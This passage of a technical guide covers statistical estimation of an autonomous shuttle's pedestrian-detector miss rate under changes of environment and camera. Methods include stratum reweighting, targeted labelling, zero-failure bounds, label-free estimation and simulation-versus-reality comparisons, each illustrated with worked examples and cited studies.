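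*Control+Shift* (2024), however, generated datasets at controlled distances from the training data and found that the drop in accuracy was mostly a linear function of distance. The slope differed between models, so a team would have to measure it for its own detector. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021) describes how to do this by measuring accuracy and distance on several known shifts and fitting a regression. This requires labelled data for each of those shifts, and the less they resemble the new shift, the less reliable the prediction. For example, a regression fitted on rain and fog is weak evidence of how a detector will perform with a different lens.

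If only the shares of conditions change, total variation does give a firm limit. Let r_k be the detector's miss rate in stratum k, the same in the test data and on the route. The overall miss rates then differ by

R_target − R_test = Σ (p_k − q_k) r_k

and this difference can't exceed a simple product:

|R_target − R_test| ≤ TV × (r_max − r_min)

This is because turning the test shares into the target shares means moving a fraction TV of the appearances from one stratum to another. Each move changes the chance of a miss by at most the difference between the highest and lowest miss rates. If TV is 0.25 and the shuttle's miss rates lie between 2% and 10%, the overall rate can change by at most 0.25 × 8, or 2 percentage points. The actual change may be much smaller. If a quarter of the appearances move between strata with equal miss rates, the overall rate stays the same.

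The limit depends on knowing the rate for each stratum. Because there are only 60 appearances on wet nights, the engineer should use the upper end of the confidence interval for that stratum. If a stratum has no test images, its rate could be anything up to 100%, and the limit becomes almost meaningless.

A new camera escapes the limit altogether, because it changes the rates themselves. If s_k is the miss rate in stratum k with the new camera, the difference becomes

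R_target − R_test = Σ (p_k − q_k) r_k + Σ p_k (s_k − r_k)

Total variation limits the first sum but not the second. In Bader and colleagues' simulator experiment, the total variation between conditions was zero, yet most of the detectors lost nearly all their accuracy with an unfamiliar field of view. The limit also doesn't cover the unlit stretch of road included under "night". Neither the attribute table nor the feature distance gives s_k, so the engineer still needs labelled images from the new camera.

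## Estimating the failure rate in the target environment

The shuttle engineer wants to know what share of pedestrian appearances the detector will miss on the route. There are three ways to estimate this, and they rest on different assumptions.

| Method | What the engineer needs | What the estimate assumes | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweight the test results | Test results for each stratum, and the strata's shares on the route | Every stratum occurs in the test data, and its miss rate is the same on the route | Only the frequency of conditions has changed |
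| Label a sample from the target | Recordings from the route with the final camera, and people to label them | The sample is a random draw from what the shuttle will meet | The camera or the look of the scenes has changed, or the release depends on the figure |
| Estimate from unlabelled target data | Raw recordings from the route, and labelled data from elsewhere for calibration | The detector's outputs relate to its errors as they did in the calibration data | Nobody has labelled anything yet and the engineer wants a first indication |

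Reweighting takes very little work once the test results are sorted by stratum, so it makes sense to do it first and then spend the labelling budget on whatever affects the reweighted figure most.

### Reweighting the test results

Suppose the test set has grown to 10,000 appearances in the same proportions as before. The engineer multiplies each stratum's miss rate in the test, r_k, by its share on the route, p_k, and adds up the results:

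R = Σ p_k r_k

| Stratum | Test appearances | Misses | Miss rate | Share on the route | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 7,000 | 35 | 0.5% | 45% | 0.225% |
| Wet day | 1,500 | 15 | 1.0% | 15% | 0.150% |
| Dry night | 1,200 | 24 | 2.0% | 30% | 0.600% |
| Wet night | 300 | 15 | 5.0% | 10% | 0.500% |
| Total | 10,000 | 89 | 0.89% | 100% | 1.475% |

A test report would give 0.89%. The same detector, with the same miss rate in every stratum, would miss 1.475% of the people on the route. (This is the risk formula of Moustafa and colleagues with a penalty of 1 for each miss.)

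Wet nights account for 17% of the misses in the test but a third of those on the route. Their miss rate is estimated from only 300 appearances, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, about 3% to 8%. That uncertainty alone means the overall rate could be from 1.3% to 1.8%. Dry nights account for 41% of the misses on the route, more than wet nights, because they are three times as common.

Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, since it relies more on the small strata. The interval for the overall rate is about 1.1% to 1.8%, compared with 0.7% to 1.1% for the unweighted figure. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, work out when the trade is worth making. They wanted to compare versions of a self-driving system that had met different traffic on the road, and they let a network group the recorded scenes instead of choosing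 strata by hand. With n test samples, the expected squared errors of the two estimates are roughly

unweighted: Δ² + σ² ÷ n

reweighted: σ_w² ÷ n

where Δ is the error caused by the wrong proportions, and σ² and σ_w² are the variances of a single observation without and with weights. Reweighting wins if Δ² is larger than the variance it adds. For the shuttle, Δ is 0.585 percentage points, and its square is about fourteen times the added variance. With a test set of only 700 appearances the two would be about equal. Even then, a safety case is better off with the reweighted figure and its wide interval, because the unweighted one is too low and its narrow interval hides that.

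Lu and colleagues also cap the weights so that a few samples from a rare condition can't dominate the result. The cap needs care in safety work because it can make the estimated failure rate too low. For the shuttle, wet nights have a weight of 3.3 (10% divided by 3%) and dry nights 2.5. Capping the weights at 2 would lower the estimate from 1.475% to 1.28%, because it moves the proportions back towards those of the test data, which has mostly easy conditions.

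### When reweighting fails

Lu and colleagues state two conditions for their method, and both apply to the shuttle's table. Anything that can happen in the target environment must also occur in the test data, and within each group of similar scenes, the expected result must be the same in both.

The unlit stretch of road violates the first condition. Suppose 5% of the appearances on the route happen there, and the engineer had counted them as dry nights. The lit strata then contribute 1.375% to the overall miss rate, and the unlit road adds 5% of its own unknown miss rate, so the total could be anywhere from 1.4% to 6.4%. Changing the weights cannot narrow this range, so the engineer has to record data on that stretch, light it, or remove it from the ODD.

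The new camera violates the second condition. The presence of wheelchair users at the hospital also violates it if the detector finds them less often than people on foot, because the mix of people on a "dry day" differs between the route and the test. Putting wheelchair users in a separate stratum fixes this if the test data contain enough of them, but it doesn't fix the problem with the camera.

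The target shares may also be wrong. If a rainy autumn doubled the share of wet nights to 20%, with correspondingly fewer dry days, the overall rate would be 1.925%. The interval of 1.1% to 1.8% treats the shares as exact, so the engineer should calculate the rate for several plausible sets of shares and report the highest. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* distinguishes more generally between the integrity of evidence, which a confidence interval concerns, and the validity of that evidence. For example, an interval calculated from the old camera's images would be just as narrow even if the new camera were useless.

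### Labelling a sample from the target environment

The engineer fits the new camera to the shuttle, records on wet evenings along the route, and has 1,000 pedestrians labelled. The detector misses 80 of them, or 8%, with an interval of about 6.4% to 9.9%. Replacing the table's 5% with 8% raises the overall rate to 1.775%, twice the figure in the test report.

The rise from 0.89% to 1.775% has two parts. The change in frequencies adds 0.585 percentage points, taking the rate from 0.89% to 1.475%. The change in appearance adds the other 0.3 points, because the miss rate is 3 points higher for 10% of the appearances. The engineer could have predicted the first part from the timetable and the weather records, but not the second.

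"Appearance" here covers everything that differs within the stratum, including the dirtier lens and the hospital's visitors. Some of the 3-point difference may also be chance, because the old figure of 5% was so uncertain. The 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly 0 to 6 points. If the engineer needs to know how much of the difference the camera caused, the best way to find out is to mount both cameras side by side and compare their results on the same people. Estimating the overall rate doesn't require knowing the cause, because the 8% was measured on the route with the right camera.

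The other three strata, which make up 90% of the appearances, have not been checked with the new camera. If their miss rates also rose by a factor of 1.6, the overall rate would be 2.36%. A rise from 2% to 3% on dry nights alone would add another 0.3 points to the overall rate, as much as the increase on wet nights added. The 1.775% figure therefore combines one stratum measured with the new camera and three measured with the old, and the safety case should describe it that way.

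Using all 1,000 labels on wet nights was right if the engineer wanted to find out whether the new camera fails badly in the hardest conditions. To estimate the overall rate, it is better to spread the labels across all four conditions. The estimate is most precise when each stratum's number of labels is proportional to p_k √(r_k (1 − r_k)), a standard result from survey statistics. With the miss rates from the test, this gives about 290 labels for dry days, 135 for wet days, 380 for dry nights and 195 for wet nights. The overall rate would then be accurate only to within about 0.7 percentage points either way, but it would no longer depend on the old camera.

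The sample has to be random within each stratum, so recording times should follow the timetable rather than the crew's convenience. Labelers must also search the whole image, because they can't find people the detector missed if they only check the boxes it drew.

### Getting more from each label

Most target images show no failure, so a random sample spends most of its labels on successes. The engineer can instead choose images where the detector seems unsure, as long as the estimate corrects for the choice. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) lists several such corrections. In the simplest, known as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, each failure counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection:

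θ = (1 ÷ N) Σ y_i ÷ π_i

N is the number of recorded images, y_i is 1 if image i contains a failure and 0 otherwise, and π_i is the probability with which the engineer selected it. Suppose 5,000 of 50,000 images contain a doubtful box. The engineer labels 10% of these and 1% of the others, and finds 60 failures among the 500 doubtful images and 5 among the 450 others. The uncorrected failure rate is 65 out of 950, or 6.8%. Weighting each failure by 1/π_i corrects this to (60 × 10 + 5 × 100) ÷ 50,000, or 2.2%.

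The five failures among the unsuspicious images account for almost half of that 2.2%, so one more or one fewer would change the result noticeably. They are probably also the most serious failures, because when the detector produces no box for a person, nothing in its output makes the image look suspicious. Not labeling any unsuspicious images in order to reduce labeling work would therefore be a mistake.

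The benefit of this kind of sampling depends on the data. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) compares several sampling designs on classifiers. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, dividing the images into strata did not improve on random sampling, but combining strata with unequal selection probabilities reached a relative efficiency of about 9 with 100 labels. Digits are easy to classify, and a gain that large depends on the classifier being unsure when it is wrong.

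A second approach uses a larger model to label the images that people don't have time for. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes the method, called prediction-powered inference. Let Z be 1 if a person finds a missed pedestrian in a frame, and g be 1 if the large model reports one. With L frames labelled by people and U further frames labelled only by the model, the estimate is

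θ = (λ ÷ U) Σ g + (1 ÷ L) Σ (Z − λg)

The first sum is the model's estimate for the large set. The second corrects that estimate using the model's average error on the frames that people also checked, and λ sets the weight given to the model. The combined estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the model is biased.

For example, the model reports misses in 6% of 20,000 wet-night frames. In 1,000 other frames, people find misses in 7.5% and the model reports them in 5.8%. With λ = 1, the corrected rate is 6.0 + 7.5 − 5.8, or 7.7%. If the model and the people disagree on 25 of the 1,000 frames, the standard error falls from 0.83 points with the human labels alone to about 0.52, as if people had labelled 2,500 frames. The frames that people label must be a random sample of the same recordings, not frames from the old test set.

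### How few failures a test can rule out

The shuttle's detector misses single appearances often enough for a test to count the misses. Much more rarely, it fails to detect a person at any point in the last 25 metres of an approach. A test may well record no failures of this second kind, and the engineer then has to work out how often they could still happen.

If the true probability of a failure is q and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing none in n tests is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

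(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 300 approaches without a failure, the engineer can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. To claim with the same confidence that it is below one in 10,000, the engineer needs 30,000 approaches without a failure. If the shuttle passes 300 people a day, that takes 100 days, and someone has to check every approach.

This calculation has a long history in nuclear engineering. In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) note that the software that shuts down the Sizewell B reactor was tested on 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claimed failure probability of one in 1,000. They also list the assumptions that the safety standard IEC 61508 attaches to the bound. The software must pass more than 100 tests without a failure, the tests must be independent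 of each other and have the same distribution as real use, and a reliable mechanism must detect any failure.

A reactor protection system can meet most of the conditions for estimating a failure rate from tests. Every simulated emergency should end in a shutdown, so a failure is obvious, whereas a pedestrian-detection test depends on labels that may be wrong. If the reactor software fails, its makers correct it and restart the tests. Restarting is harder for a team that retrains its detector every month, because the earlier failure-free tests were run on the old version.

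The first assumption fails for the shuttle as well, and Bishop and Povyakalo show what that costs. If the test contains n_k cases of class k and the class makes up p_k of real use, the bound becomes

q = max(p_k ÷ n_k) × ln(1 ÷ α)

where 1 − α is the confidence, so that ln(1 ÷ α) is about 3 at 95%. The maximum appears because the test can't exclude that all the remaining failures belong to the class with the fewest tests for its share. For the shuttle this class is wet nights. With 10,000 approaches in the proportions of the test data and no failure, the simple bound would be 0.03%. The mismatch raises it to 0.1%, as if there had been only 3,000 tests. To get back to 0.03%, the engineer needs 700 more wet nights and 1,800 more dry nights, and no more days.

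In their example, one class is expected to make up 0.2% of use and gets 6 of the 3,000 tests. If its real share turns out to be 10.2%, the bound on the failure rate rises about fortyfold, from 0.1% to 4%. With 300 extra tests of that class, the bound would have risen only by a factor of 2.3. This is a good reason to test rare conditions more often than their expected share requires, since a few hundred well-chosen tests limit the effect of misjudging how common those conditions are in the target environment.

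### Why a thousand frames are not a thousand tests

All these bounds and intervals assume independent tests, and consecutive video frames are far from independent. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 3,000 frames in 100 seconds. If the detector finds every person in every frame, the rule above seems to give a miss rate below 0.1%. But if the frames show only 20 people, and the detector tends to find or miss the same person throughout, there are only about 20 independent tests, and the bound is 14%.

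Between these extremes, survey statisticians divide the number of observations by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of images per person and ρ is the correlation between results for the same person. Suppose the 300 wet-night appearances in the test came from 60 people with five images each, and ρ is 0.6. The divisor is 3.4, so the 300 appearances are worth about 88. The interval for their miss rate then widens from 3–8% to about 2–12%.

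Counting larger units is simpler. In *Bootstrapping confidence*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021) apply the same statistics to autonomous vehicles and suggest that one test could be a whole trip. For the shuttle, a sensible unit is one approach to one person. This also fits the safety requirement better, because the requirement limits how often the detector may miss the same person.

Even results for different people are not fully independent if the shuttle recorded them on the same evening, in the same rain and with the same smear on the lens. Suppose the engineer recorded the 1,000 wet-night pedestrians on five evenings, and 50 of the 80 misses happened on one evening. Whether 8% is a good estimate then depends heavily on how often such evenings occur, and five evenings are too few to estimate that. The interval would reflect this uncertainty if the engineer calculated it by resampling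 whole evenings. Recording 50 people on each of twenty evenings would have given a more reliable estimate from the same number of labels.

If some dependence between tests remains, the engineer can account for doubt about independence in the calculation. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) derives conservative bounds for tests without failures, without assuming independence.

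### The operational-profile method

Four strata are a coarse description of everything a camera can see. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, proposed dividing the inputs much more finely. The operational profile, a concept from software engineering, is the probability of each possible input in service. (Burton's P_ODD plays the same part in the safety contract.) If Op(x) is the profile and I(x) is 1 when the model gets input x wrong and 0 otherwise, the failure rate is

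λ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, extended the method to images. It has four steps:

1. Divide the input space into small cells. In the data, inputs with different correct answers are always at least some distance apart, and the cells must be smaller than that distance, so that everything in a cell has the same correct answer.
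2. Estimate the probability Op_i of each cell by smoothing over recorded inputs. This needs no labels.
3. Estimate the failure rate λ_i within each cell by generating random inputs there and counting how many the model gets wrong.
4. Combine them as λ = Σ Op_i λ_i, and carry the uncertainty of both estimates through to the result.

The last formula is the shuttle's reweighting with cells in place of strata. The third step differs by testing the model on many small variations around each recorded input, so the estimate includes the model's brittleness.

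In their introductory example, Dong and colleagues use points on a square as inputs and divide the square into 62,500 cells. The average failure rate is 0.30% when all cells count equally and 0.49% when they are weighted by the operational profile. The weighted rate is higher because the points are concentrated near the boundary between the two classes, where the model makes most of its errors.

Yet the model's error on the test data is 1.80%. If those data represent real use, as the method assumes, that is also a direct estimate of the failure rate, and it is nearly four times as high. Dong and colleagues take the difference as a sign that the model is robust. A more worrying explanation is the treatment of cells without labelled data, for which the model's own majority vote decides the correct answer. A cell in which the model is always wrong then counts as free of errors. (The upper bound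 they print, 0.4899%, also looks too tight. By their formula and the printed variance it would be about 0.88%.)

An image has too many pixels for this division, so Dong and colleagues compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers with a second network, estimate the profile from these, and test a random selection of cells. They tried the method on a simulated underwater vehicle and on a small wheeled robot that recognises five traffic signs. On the robot, training against adversarial examples reduced the detector's average precision from 0.98 to 0.81. The method's results indicated that such training can make the model less reliable overall, although a test of robustness alone could have suggested that it made the model more reliable.

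The method depends on seven assumptions, which Dong and colleagues list and discuss openly:

- Inputs with different correct answers are separated by some distance, and the data suffice to estimate it.
- The data represent the operational profile.
- All inputs in a cell have the same correct answer.
- In every cell, the model does better than random guessing.
- Inputs are evenly distributed within a cell.
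- The estimates for the cells are independent of one another.
- For images, the random choice of cells is the main source of uncertainty, so errors in the estimated profile and in the cells' failure rates hardly matter.

They concede that the independence of the cells is hard to justify and that the data often don't represent real use. The fourth assumption is the least plausible for a pedestrian detector, because a systematic weakness is a region where the model fails most of the time. The definition of λ also treats successive inputs as independent, so the problem with video applies here too.

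The method is attractive for the shuttle because the profile could come from raw recordings made with the new camera. But most of those images would fall into cells without labels, where the method relies on the model's own output to judge whether the model is correct. The case studies also cover only whether the model classifies an object correctly. Dong and colleagues leave claims about an object's position, timing and tracking for later, and for the underwater vehicle they removed all images that showed more than one kind of object. The method is useful for organising the argument, and its list of assumptions is a good checklist, but its output is not yet a sufficient basis for releasing a shuttle.

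### Predicting performance without labels

In automated model evaluation, engineers try to estimate a detector's accuracy from its own outputs, without labels from the route. The simplest method is to average the detector's confidence in its boxes and treat a drop in that average as a sign of lower accuracy.

*Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (Yoo, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, PCR, that uses more of the detector's output. A typical detector proposes many overlapping boxes, then keeps the most confident one in each place. PCR compares the kept boxes with the discarded ones. If many confident boxes surround a confident final box, the detection is probably right. If a final box has low confidence but closely matches the discarded boxes around it, the detector has probably mistaken something else for a person.

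They average both scores over a set of images and fit a straight line that predicts the detector's mean average precision (mAP) on a scale from 0 to 100. To fit the line, they need some labelled images on which the detector does well and others on which it does badly, so they take public datasets and add noise, blur, fog, snow and other corruptions at five strengths. They then predict the score on a dataset not used in the fit. They did this for pedestrians with nine datasets and four detectors.

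| Method | What it measures | Average error for pedestrians | Average error for vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | The detector's confidence in its boxes | 6.03 | 9.27 |
| Box stability | How much the boxes move when the network's features are disturbed at random | 6.22 | 6.94 |
| PCR | Agreement between kept and discarded boxes | 3.57 | 4.61 |

The errors are in points of mAP, averaged over two ways of altering the images for the fit. PCR is clearly better than the older methods, and the test is fair because the held-out datasets are real recordings from other places. Still, the detectors scored between about 0 and 40 on the altered images, so an error of 3.6 points is substantial. The error also grows with the strength of the corruption, so the prediction is least accurate where the detector performs worst.

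The shuttle engineer also can't convert mAP into a miss rate, and telling 1.475% from 1.775% would require far more precision than anything in the table shows. PCR also works only with boxes, so a person for whom the detector proposes no box adds nothing to either score, even though this is the failure that matters most. The prediction can still be right if such misses occur alongside visible problems elsewhere in the image, as they do in heavy fog, but they may not with a new lens that makes distant people too small to detect.

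Related work has the same limits. *LanePerf* (2025) adapts five methods from image classification to lane-marking detection, and proposes a new framework because those methods have limitations there. *Cumulative Consensus Score* (2025) has a narrower aim but may be more useful. It compares a new detector with an established one on the same unlabelled images, by how consistently each places its boxes. This can help a team choose between two detectors, but the better one may still miss too many people.

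When these methods are wrong, they tend to be too optimistic. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) finds that estimates based on average confidence usually overstate a detector's performance after the environment has changed. The overstatement is closely related to the difference between the proportion of each class in the detector's outputs and its true proportion. For example, a pedestrian detector that confidently mistakes people for background on wet nights would miss more people while its average confidence stayed high. The paper proposes a correction that compares the detector's outputs with a reference that doesn't depend on them.

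Methods that estimate the failure rate without labels cannot detect some changes. For example, a dim upright smudge a few pixels wide might be a bollard nine times out of ten on the main roads where the car recorded the test data, but a person nine times out of ten outside the hospital. The images and the detector's outputs are the same in both places, so any estimate calculated from them is also the same, even though the miss rate is very different. Statisticians call this concept shift, a change in the correct answer for a given input. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a paper on models for tabular data, lists it as undetectable without labels from the new environment. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods for estimating performance without labels commonly assume there is no concept shift, and that researchers have mostly studied these methods under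 strong assumptions about where a change in the data comes from.

A label-free score is therefore too weak to support a release, but it can help engineers decide what to label. If the score for one wet evening is much lower than for the others, the engineer should have that evening's recordings labelled first, along with a random sample from the evenings whose scores look normal.

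## Using simulated and synthetic test images

Some situations the shuttle will meet are almost impossible to record. A child may run out from behind a parked van on a wet night only once in several years, and nobody can ask a child to do it for a test. A simulator can produce the scene in minutes and repeat it with the child a metre further left. It also supplies an exact label, because the program sets the child's position. Recorded data can be narrow by comparison. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, tested networks that steer a car, and the real videos available to them showed only sunny weather.

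A simulated image comes from another collection environment, one whose camera, streets and people exist only in software. The engineer can choose how often each condition occurs, but the appearance of a pedestrian in that condition, p(x | y, o), depends on the renderer. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, name two errors that can result. A false alarm is a failure in simulation that does not recur in reality, so engineers waste time on a defect of the simulator. False confidence arises when the simulation is easier than reality and hides a failure that the real system has. Simulated images therefore need an argument about the environment for both passes and failures, whereas recorded images need one mainly for passes.

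### What each kind of image gets wrong

In a 3D engine, such as Unreal Engine or Unity, the engineer builds a virtual street and photographs it with a virtual camera. The typical flaw is that the virtual world is too simple. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) examines digital twins (virtual copies) of real intersections in Hannover and Los Angeles, which researchers use to train laser-based (LiDAR) detectors. The paper reports that the twins contain no walking pedestrians, that virtual objects are smaller than real ones, and that the boxes around them are tighter than those human annotators draw. The twin in the driving dataset *DrivIng* (2026) replaces each recorded vehicle with the most similar model in a library, so an unusual vehicle may become an ordinary one.

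Other teams start from a real photograph and add fog, snow or noise, as Sahu and Carlan did with artificial snow in their stop-sign test. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, divide such disturbances into sensor defects, such as faulty pixels, and changes in external conditions, such as weather. The street and the person in the image are still real, and the original label usually still applies. The typical flaw is that the rest of the scene doesn't respond to the added weather. Pedestrians don't open umbrellas in artificial rain, and simple versions leave the road dry and free of reflections.

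Generative models learn from large collections of real images and can produce new ones or make a rendered image look like a photograph. The results can look very realistic, but their content may be wrong. For example, an engineer might ask for a person behind a pram and get an image of only the pram. If the label is based on the request, it includes a person who isn't in the image, and the test counts the perception system's correct output as a miss. Someone therefore has to check these labels as carefully as labels made by people.

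Many teams combine the methods by rendering a scene and then translating it with a generative model. In *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026), detectors trained on real images scored higher on the translated scenes than on the rendered ones. The higher scores are encouraging, but they don't show that a detector would fail on the same scenes in reality.

### Comparing matched scenes

To find that out, the engineer rebuilds recorded scenes in the simulator and compares the detector's results one by one.

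1. Choose recorded scenes at random within each condition, including scenes in which the detector succeeded. A sample of real failures alone could never reveal a false alarm.
2. Rebuild each scene with the same camera position, people, vehicles, light and weather. The *DrivIng* twin does this from timestamps and labelled 3D positions, and can replay every road user along the recorded path.
3. Run the same version of the detector on both scenes and apply the same pass criterion.
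4. Count the scenes that fail in both, only in simulation, only in reality, and in neither.
5. Record some of the real scenes twice, to see how much the results vary without a simulator. *A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation* (2022) uses comparisons between real images as a baseline in this way.
6. Report the counts for each condition, with the versions of the detector, simulator and camera model.

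Chen and Negrut (2024), in *Instance Performance Difference*, paired individual rocks in real and synthetic pictures of lunar terrain. They used the differences in detection between the paired rocks to find the most realistic way of making the synthetic pictures.

Few studies of automated driving directly compare failures in simulation with failures in reality. Of the 235 studies in the 2026 survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues, 132 made a direct or matched comparison between simulation and reality, but only eight reported how often the system passed, failed or had to hand over control.

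Suppose the engineer uses simulation to recreate 400 wet-night approaches by the shuttle toward different people, half on lit streets and half on the unlit stretch. An approach fails if the detector misses the person in more than one in five frames.

| Condition | Scenes | Fail in both | Fail only in simulation | Fail only in reality | Pass in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet night, lit street | 200 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 185 |
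| Wet night, unlit stretch | 200 | 3 | 17 | 17 | 163 |
| Total | 400 | 12 | 20 | 20 | 348 |

The detector fails on 32 of the 400 approaches in reality and 32 in simulation, or 8% each, but the simulator reproduces only 12 of the 32 real failures. Matching failure rates therefore don't show that the simulator is accurate. Neither does the 90% agreement between the two results (360 of 400), because a simulator in which the detector never failed would agree in 368. The share of real failures that the simulator reproduces is a more useful measure.

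The results for each condition show why. On lit streets, the simulator reproduced nine of twelve real failures. On the unlit stretch, it reproduced three of twenty, when about two matches would be expected by chance. The simulator may render headlights on a dark road poorly. The engineer can use it to search for failures on wet, lit streets, but should ignore its results for the unlit stretch, including the passes.

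Even nine out of twelve is a rough figure, with a 95% interval from about 47% to 91%. Interpreting it also requires the baseline from step 5. If a second real recording repeated only ten of the twelve failures, the simulator would be reproducing them nearly as well as a real recording does.

The counts are evidence about how the system handles a child running into the road only if some of the matched scenes contain one. This is the main weakness of the procedure, because engineers most need simulation for scenes that they can't record. They can partly address it by filming a child-sized dummy on a closed track and rebuilding that scene in the simulator. They still have to judge whether the results for a dummy apply to a child, but that requires a much smaller assumption than trusting the simulator outright.

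### The right output for a different reason

A detector can also give the same result on both scenes of a matched pair for unrelated reasons. It might find the real person by the legs and the rendered person by an unnaturally sharp outline. It then passes on both scenes, but would miss the real person if a pram hid the legs.

Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, look for such cases. For each image, a program searches for a small change that shifts the model's output by a set amount, and records how strongly it had to change each part of the image. This gives a map M of the places that matter most to the output. The difference between the real and the synthetic image is then

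D = (1 ÷ n) Σ (M_real,p − M_synthetic,p)²

where p runs over the n cells of a grid. A small D means that the model relied on similar parts of both images.

The researchers tested ten image generators on matched scenes from KITTI and its virtual copy, using three fixed models. One model predicts the steering angle, and the other two mark the drivable area and the lane lines. D was at best weakly related to how closely the images or the outputs agreed. In a control test, the researchers planted a known difference in what the model relied on, and D revealed it even though the outputs agreed.

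None of the three models detects pedestrians, and the search that produces the maps is noisy. Safaei and colleagues describe the measure as a diagnostic, not a safety certificate. It is also not yet proven to improve simulators. *Quantifying Fidelity* (2025), which introduced the measure, reported that using it to tune image generation brought the maps closer together, but Safaei and colleagues found no advantage on their new benchmark. For the shuttle, the maps would be most useful for investigating why a particular pair disagrees.

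### Do failures carry over to a real vehicle?

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compared simulation with reality for two driving systems on a small indoor car. One was a neural network that steered directly from camera images. The other used LiDAR to locate obstacles and planned a path around them. Each drove an easy course and a hard course in one room, and a third course in a room with a different floor and background.

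The researchers also tried two mixtures of simulation and reality. In one, the real car drove while receiving only simulated sensor data. In the other, called mixed reality, a program inserted virtual objects into the real sensor data. The table gives the number of runs in which the car hit an obstacle or left the lane.

| System and course | Reality | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensor data | Mixed reality |
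|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
| LiDAR, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| LiDAR, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| LiDAR, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

The camera results are the most troubling because the simulator's errors went in both directions. The same network in the same simulator produced false alarms on the hard course and false confidence in the new room. A team therefore can't correct for these errors with a fixed safety margin.

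The researchers traced the LiDAR system's failures to perception by giving the planner the true positions of the obstacles and repeating the hard course. The car then completed all eight runs in both reality and simulation. The simulated sensor data had hidden the perception failures.

The numbers are small enough that, if the LiDAR system were equally likely to fail in both settings, a split as uneven as four failures to none would still occur about one time in thirteen. The corresponding chance for the camera result on the hard course is less than one in a hundred, but that result comes from a single layout that the car drove repeatedly. Lambertenghi and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator was not fully photorealistic, which may have widened the gap. The good match for mixed reality is less surprising than it looks because most of each image was real. The experiment still shows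 that failures in either setting may not carry over to the other, even with a carefully matched track and obstacles.

### Recorded images and a vehicle that reacts

When a team tests a detector on recorded video, its output has no effect on the next image, but on the road it affects what the camera records next. If the shuttle's detector misses a woman at 30 metres, the shuttle keeps its speed and the next images show her closer. She may then be easier to detect, or the shuttle may already be too close to stop. If the detector mistakes a poster for a pedestrian, the shuttle brakes and spends longer in front of the poster.

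Ul Haq and colleagues compared two kinds of test on three steering networks in more than 700 scenarios. In one, they fed each network a fixed sequence of images and measured the error in its steering angle. In the other, the network steered a simulated car, and they looked for safety violations. Both tests used simulated images, so image realism can't explain the differences between their results.

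Every large steering error on the fixed images corresponded to a severe violation in tests where the car reacted. But many violations happened without any large error on the fixed images, because small steering errors added up as the car drifted. So here too, a failure on fixed images was more informative than a pass. The researchers searched for conditions in which the fixed-image test could replace the other, but found none in which the two agreed with a probability above 71%. The size of the disagreement may differ for pedestrian detectors, whose errors pass through tracking and braking before they move the car.

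More recent comparisons concern whole driving systems. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for eight systems on NAVSIM, which uses recorded traffic, and Bench2Drive, a simulator in which other road users react. The overall scores ranked the systems similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, but NAVSIM's collision score alone had a correlation of only 0.45 with the Bench2Drive score. In *iPad* (2025), which tested 20 training checkpoints of a driving system, the correlation for collision scores was negative. The researchers suspect this is because recorded traffic doesn't react. For example, a recorded driver can't slow down to let the car in, so a sensible merge may count as a collision.

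These correlations are weaker evidence about safety than they seem. Bench2Drive's score also penalises slow driving, and the system with the best collision score came fifth overall, partly for that reason. All eight collision scores lay between 97.8 and 99.5, so the systems barely differ on this measure. With only eight systems, a correlation of 0.45 is also consistent with a true correlation anywhere from moderately negative to strongly positive.

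An easy first step is to calculate how each error on recorded images would affect the vehicle's braking. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes recording the hardest braking that a missed object would require and the speed that a vehicle would lose by braking for an object that isn't there. A shuttle travelling at 30 km/h that detects a person 25 metres ahead has to brake at about 1.4 m/s² to stop in time. If it detects the person only at 10 metres, it has to brake at about 3.5 m/s². Both figures assume that braking starts without delay.

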